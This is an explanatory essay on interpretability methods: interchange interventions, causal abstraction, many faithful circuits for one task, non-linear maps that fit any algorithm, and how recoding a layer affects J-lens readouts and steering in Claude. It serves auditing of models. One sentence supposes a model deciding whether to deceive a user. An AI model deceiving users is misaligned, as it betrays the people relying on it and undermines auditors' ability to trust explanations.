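To test this map, we run the network on two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. We then run it on the base again, but overwrite the part of the activation that stands for $S$ with its value from the source. This is called an interchange intervention. We do the same to the algorithm and compare the outputs:

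$$N\big(b;\; h_S \leftarrow h_S(s)\big) \;=\; A\big(b;\; S \leftarrow S(s)\big)$$

The left side is the network's output after the intervention, and the right side is the algorithm's. If the two sides are equal for every choice of $b$ and $s$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The interchange accuracy is the share of pairs $(b, s)$ for which they are equal.

For example, the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7) produce the activations (3, 3) and (9, 7). Copying the first number from the source gives (9, 3), so the network outputs 12. The algorithm also gives 9 + 3 = 12. A rival algorithm that starts by adding $y$ and $z$ gives the same answers to all ordinary questions, but predicts 1 + 12 = 13 here. No other map could make the rival's prediction correct, because it depends on $y$ separately from $x$, and the activation contains only their total.

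Because a part can also be a direction, researchers can translate an activation into new coordinates before dividing it into parts. In the small network, for example, we can describe the activation by the sum and the difference of its two numbers. If we copy the sum from the source and keep the difference from the base, we get (8, 8), and the network outputs 16. An algorithm that has already computed $x+y+z$ at this layer would give the same output. The layer therefore passes the test both for this algorithm and for one that still has to add $z$. The interventions rule out the algorithm that starts with $y+z$, but they don't show when the last addition happens.

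Real models seldom pass this test perfectly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, it compared variables for single numbers, sums of two numbers and the total, and found abstractions that were only partly faithful. The two-hop swaps in Claude, which sometimes failed, are a rough version of the same test.

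### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation of a network's computation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which simpler logic gates the network uses and where.

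One common strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on its own, and then interpret the circuit's neurons. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The opposite strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for places in the network where it passes the interchange test. The researchers tried two algorithms on the same network, and both passed perfectly, with 159 ways to map them onto its activations.

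Some of the interpretations counted in these totals differ only slightly. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, and some pairs differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of inputs that the earlier gates never produce. An experimenter could force that combination and see which of the two is right.

Other disagreements are harder to remove. One neuron in this circuit has three levels of activation, much like the electronic gate that Shagrir describes:

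| Inputs to the network | Neuron's activation | Read as 1 above −0.003 | Read as 1 above 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| One 0 and one 1 | Medium | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes NAND ("not both") under the lower threshold and NOR ("neither") under the higher one. Each reading is part of a complete and consistent explanation of how the circuit computes XOR. The ambiguity in Shagrir's invented device therefore also occurs in a trained network.

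Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks had fewer explanations when they had to compute up to four gates at once, so language models may have fewer too, since they have to use the same neurons for many tasks. But a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

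Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network in which two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie. Interventions on single nodes rule out both of these explanations. If the input is 0 and we set B to 1, for example, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that contains only A predicts 0. Only the explanation with both nodes predicts the result of every such intervention. The number of explanations that fit therefore depends partly on how many kinds of intervention they have to predict.

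### The same problem in language models

Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear must show why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) suggests that it doesn't disappear, proving that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some must produce almost the same output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences between these outputs don't change the answer.

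*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits for the same task in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits implemented the same function and differed only in where the computation happens, which an auditor could accept. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers have to make in such an analysis, using only defensible options, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This result is more troubling, because two competent auditors could give different explanations of the same behaviour.

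*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied groups of neurons that are sufficient for an answer in three families of language models, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative sufficient groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A close decision, such as whether to deceive a user, might therefore be harder to explain uniquely than a simple fact.

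### A map that does the work

The interchange test also depends on which maps from activations to variables researchers allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under four conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input, and must have, for every possible output, some activation that leads to it. Finally, the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

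Roughly, the proof works because the activation preserves all the information in the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and choose an activation that makes the network give the required output, so the algorithm runs in the map. For the same reason, Chalmers's machine that only prints zeros seems to test for primes. The proof doesn't apply to the small addition network, which violates the second condition because it keeps the total of $x$ and $y$ but loses the separate numbers.

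Sutter and colleagues then tested whether researchers could find such maps in practice. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order both times. They trained maps of different complexity so that Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters would agree with this algorithm under interventions.

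Only the two larger models had learned to do the task, but the most complex maps reached almost perfect interchange accuracy even on models with random weights. In the largest model, which started to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

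In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, the relevant variables were easier to find with linear maps in early layers than in the last one. With complex maps, this difference disappeared. So a conclusion about where a network holds a variable can depend on the kind of map as well as on the network.

### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, as many researchers already do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, describes a method that searches for a variable among a few directions of an activation. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly. But they have no general argument that models do, and a researcher who assumes it can't also use the results to prove it. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these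 maps had learned part of the task too.

Another remedy is to require that a map also work in cases unlike those used to fit it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn that map from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. If the map had matched the model's own variable for the order of names, it should have worked with any names.

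J-lens swaps do well by both standards, because each swap is linear and researchers don't fit its two directions to the prompts they test. When Claude answered 133 after one swap and 70 after another, the swaps couldn't have done the arithmetic, because they contain none. Researchers still choose the layers, the strength and the concepts to swap, but they have far less freedom than when training a map.

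Researchers can also accept that there are several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If a researcher wants only to predict or control a model, any explanation that does this well may be good enough. But this response works only while the explanations agree. Two explanations that fit all the tests so far may still predict different behaviour in an untested situation, and an auditor would need to know which to trust.

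### Recoding a layer

A change of coordinates shows which claims about the J-lens depend on how a network happens to write down its activations. Cut an idealized network at one layer. The earlier layers produce the activation $h$, and the function $F$ stands for everything that the later layers do to it. Now build a twin that multiplies every activation at this layer by an invertible matrix $R$, and whose later layers begin by undoing the multiplication:

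$$h' = Rh, \qquad F'(h') = F(R^{-1}h')$$

The twin gives the same output as the original on every prompt. By the chain rule, its Jacobian on each text is the original Jacobian times $R^{-1}$. The same holds for the average $J$, so

$$J' = JR^{-1}, \qquad J'h' = JR^{-1}Rh = Jh$$

The unembedding is the same too, so the J-lens shows the same words for both networks. The logit lens would usually show different words, because it applies the unembedding directly to $Rh$.

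The J-lens vectors themselves change. If $u_w$ is the unembedding row for token $w$, then

$$v_w' = (J')^\top u_w = (R^{-1})^\top v_w, \qquad v_a'^\top v_b' = v_a^\top (R^\top R)^{-1} v_b$$

The second equation shows that lengths and angles stay the same in general only if $R^\top R$ is the identity, which means that $R$ is a rotation or a reflection. (Multiplying everything by one number would also preserve the angles.)

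The two-coordinate model with "spider" and "ant" shows how much can change if $R$ doubles the second number.

| | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Vector for "spider" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vector for "ant" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Scores for "spider" and "ant" | 3 and 2.6 | 3 and 2.6 |
| Cosine of the angle between the vectors | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Activation as a combination of the vectors | 2.25 "spider" + 1.25 "ant" | 5 "ant" |
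| Scores after swapping the two amounts | 2.6 and 3 | 5 and 3 |

The readout ranks "spider" first in both networks. But the sparse decomposition of the twin's activation contains only "ant", and the swap meant to replace "spider" with "ant" raises the score for "spider" from 3 to 5.

Steering also changes. Adding $\alpha v_w'$ to the twin's activation has the same effect as adding $\alpha(R^\top R)^{-1}v_w$ to the original's. For small changes, this still promotes the word $w$ on average, whatever $R$ is, but the side effects on other words differ. For example, adding one unit of the "ant" vector raises the score for "eight" by 0.8 in the original but by only 0.2 in the twin, where the vector for "eight" has become (0, 0.5).

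This happens because a J-lens vector measures activations, and the network never has to produce that vector. Directions that come from activations behave differently. If $m$ is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of prompt, the twin's difference is $Rm$. Adding it to the twin's activation $Rh$ gives $Rh+Rm=R(h+m)$, which the later layers turn back into $h+m$, so the effect is exactly the same in both networks.

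It follows that researchers could make J-lens steering independent of the coordinates by multiplying each J-lens vector by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the activations. The twin's covariance matrix is $R\Sigma R^\top$, so the new direction $\Sigma v_w$ becomes

$$R\Sigma R^\top (R^{-1})^\top v_w = R\,\Sigma v_w$$

A difference between averages follows the same rule. If steering with $\Sigma v_w$ and steering with $v_w$ had similar effects in a real model, the choice of coordinates would matter less for that model.

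### Which claims survive

Recoding doesn't change the ranked list of words or anything researchers calculate from it alone. Gurnee and colleagues used several measures to locate the layers in which the J-space acts as a workspace, from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude. Three of them depend only on the readout: how well it predicts the next token, how strongly it favours a few words, and how long the same word stays on top across positions. These would be the same in the twin. Of two others, one compares the angles between J-lens vectors across layers and the other counts how many dimensions the vectors fill, and both could change. Since all of the measures point to roughly the same layers, the boundaries don't depend only on the choice of coordinates.

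The J-space isn't preserved in the twin, because its definition uses combinations of J-lens vectors. The finding that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations isn't preserved either. In the two-coordinate model, the best single J-lens vector accounts for 90% of the original activation's squared length but all of the twin's.

Swaps and ablations along J-lens vectors also stop working when a network is recoded, but that makes their success in Claude more informative. A network with the same outputs and readouts could have responded to the swaps differently. Claude's answer of 6 after the swap from "spider" to "ant" therefore tells us something about its activations that we couldn't have worked out from its outputs, or even its readouts. A failed swap tells us much less, because a recoded network can still carry out the same algorithm. According to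 *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an algorithm that is an abstraction of a network is also an abstraction of its recoded version, so the twin and the original share an algorithm even if J-lens swaps work only in the original.

The list of words can also depend on an arbitrary constant in the activations. Suppose the twin adds a fixed list of numbers $c$ to every activation, and its later layers subtract it again. The outputs and the Jacobian stay the same, but the readout changes from $Jh$ to $Jh+Jc$. A word could then rank high on every prompt only because of the constant. Subtracting one prompt's scores from another's, before the final normalization, cancels $Jc$, so a researcher who wants to know what is special about one prompt should compare it with a similar prompt in this way. Nonlinear recodings, such as the complex maps of Sutter and colleagues, can change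 the readout in less predictable ways.

A real transformer can't have just any such twin. Each block adds its result to the residual stream, so a recoding at one layer would also affect the sum at the next. One could recode the whole stream with a single $R$ and adjust every block to match, but normalization limits the choice of $R$ because it depends on an activation's length, and only rotations and reflections preserve all lengths. Those recodings also preserve the angles between J-lens vectors, which is a reason to take angles more seriously in a real model than in the idealized one. This doesn't show that the angle between "spider" and "ant" measures how similar the two concepts are.

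### When two methods agree

Two methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to produce the same error, so it matters when their results agree. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" on Claude Opus 4.5, the J-lens and the differences between average activations gave about the same depths for 21, 42 and 49. These differences are defined without reference to any effect on output, so an error in averaging the Jacobians, for instance, couldn't affect them.

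The choice of coordinates can't explain the agreement either, because recoding the network would change neither the order of words in a readout nor the effect of adding a difference between averages. But only two of the three matches are strong evidence, since any method would show the answer, 49, becoming important near the end of the network. Those two are the depths at which 21 and 42 become important, and both come from a single prompt.

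The two methods agree on depth, but they may not have found the same direction. Unlike the angle between their vectors, the lens score of a difference between averages doesn't depend on the coordinates, since $v_w'^\top m' = v_w^\top m$. Researchers could therefore apply the lens to the direction that changes 21 to 30. If the score for "30" rose and the score for "21" fell, the methods would also agree on the content of the change.

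Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for how activations usually vary. On questions with a hidden step that fits in one token, this lens did about as well as the J-lens at showing the step and at changing the answer through swaps. The J-lens results are therefore less likely to depend on details of the Jacobian. But both methods are designed to find states that precede saying a word, so their agreement doesn't show whether such a state represents a spider or only prepares the word "spider".

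For the arithmetic prompt, the experiments rule out some accounts of the whole computation, such as Claude multiplying out the brackets and adding 8, 34 and 7. That procedure never produces 21, so it doesn't explain why changing 21 changes the answer in the way the original order of steps implies. The step from 21 to 42 is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines "times" and "2" into a single operation, doubling, because "doubled" appears among the J-lens vectors active in the calculation and a separate 2 doesn't. But the 2 might be stored outside the J-space, where the lens wouldn't show it. To check, researchers could compute the difference between average activations for prompts that multiply by 2 and by 3, and test whether it changes the answer at a depth where swapping "doubled" has no effect.
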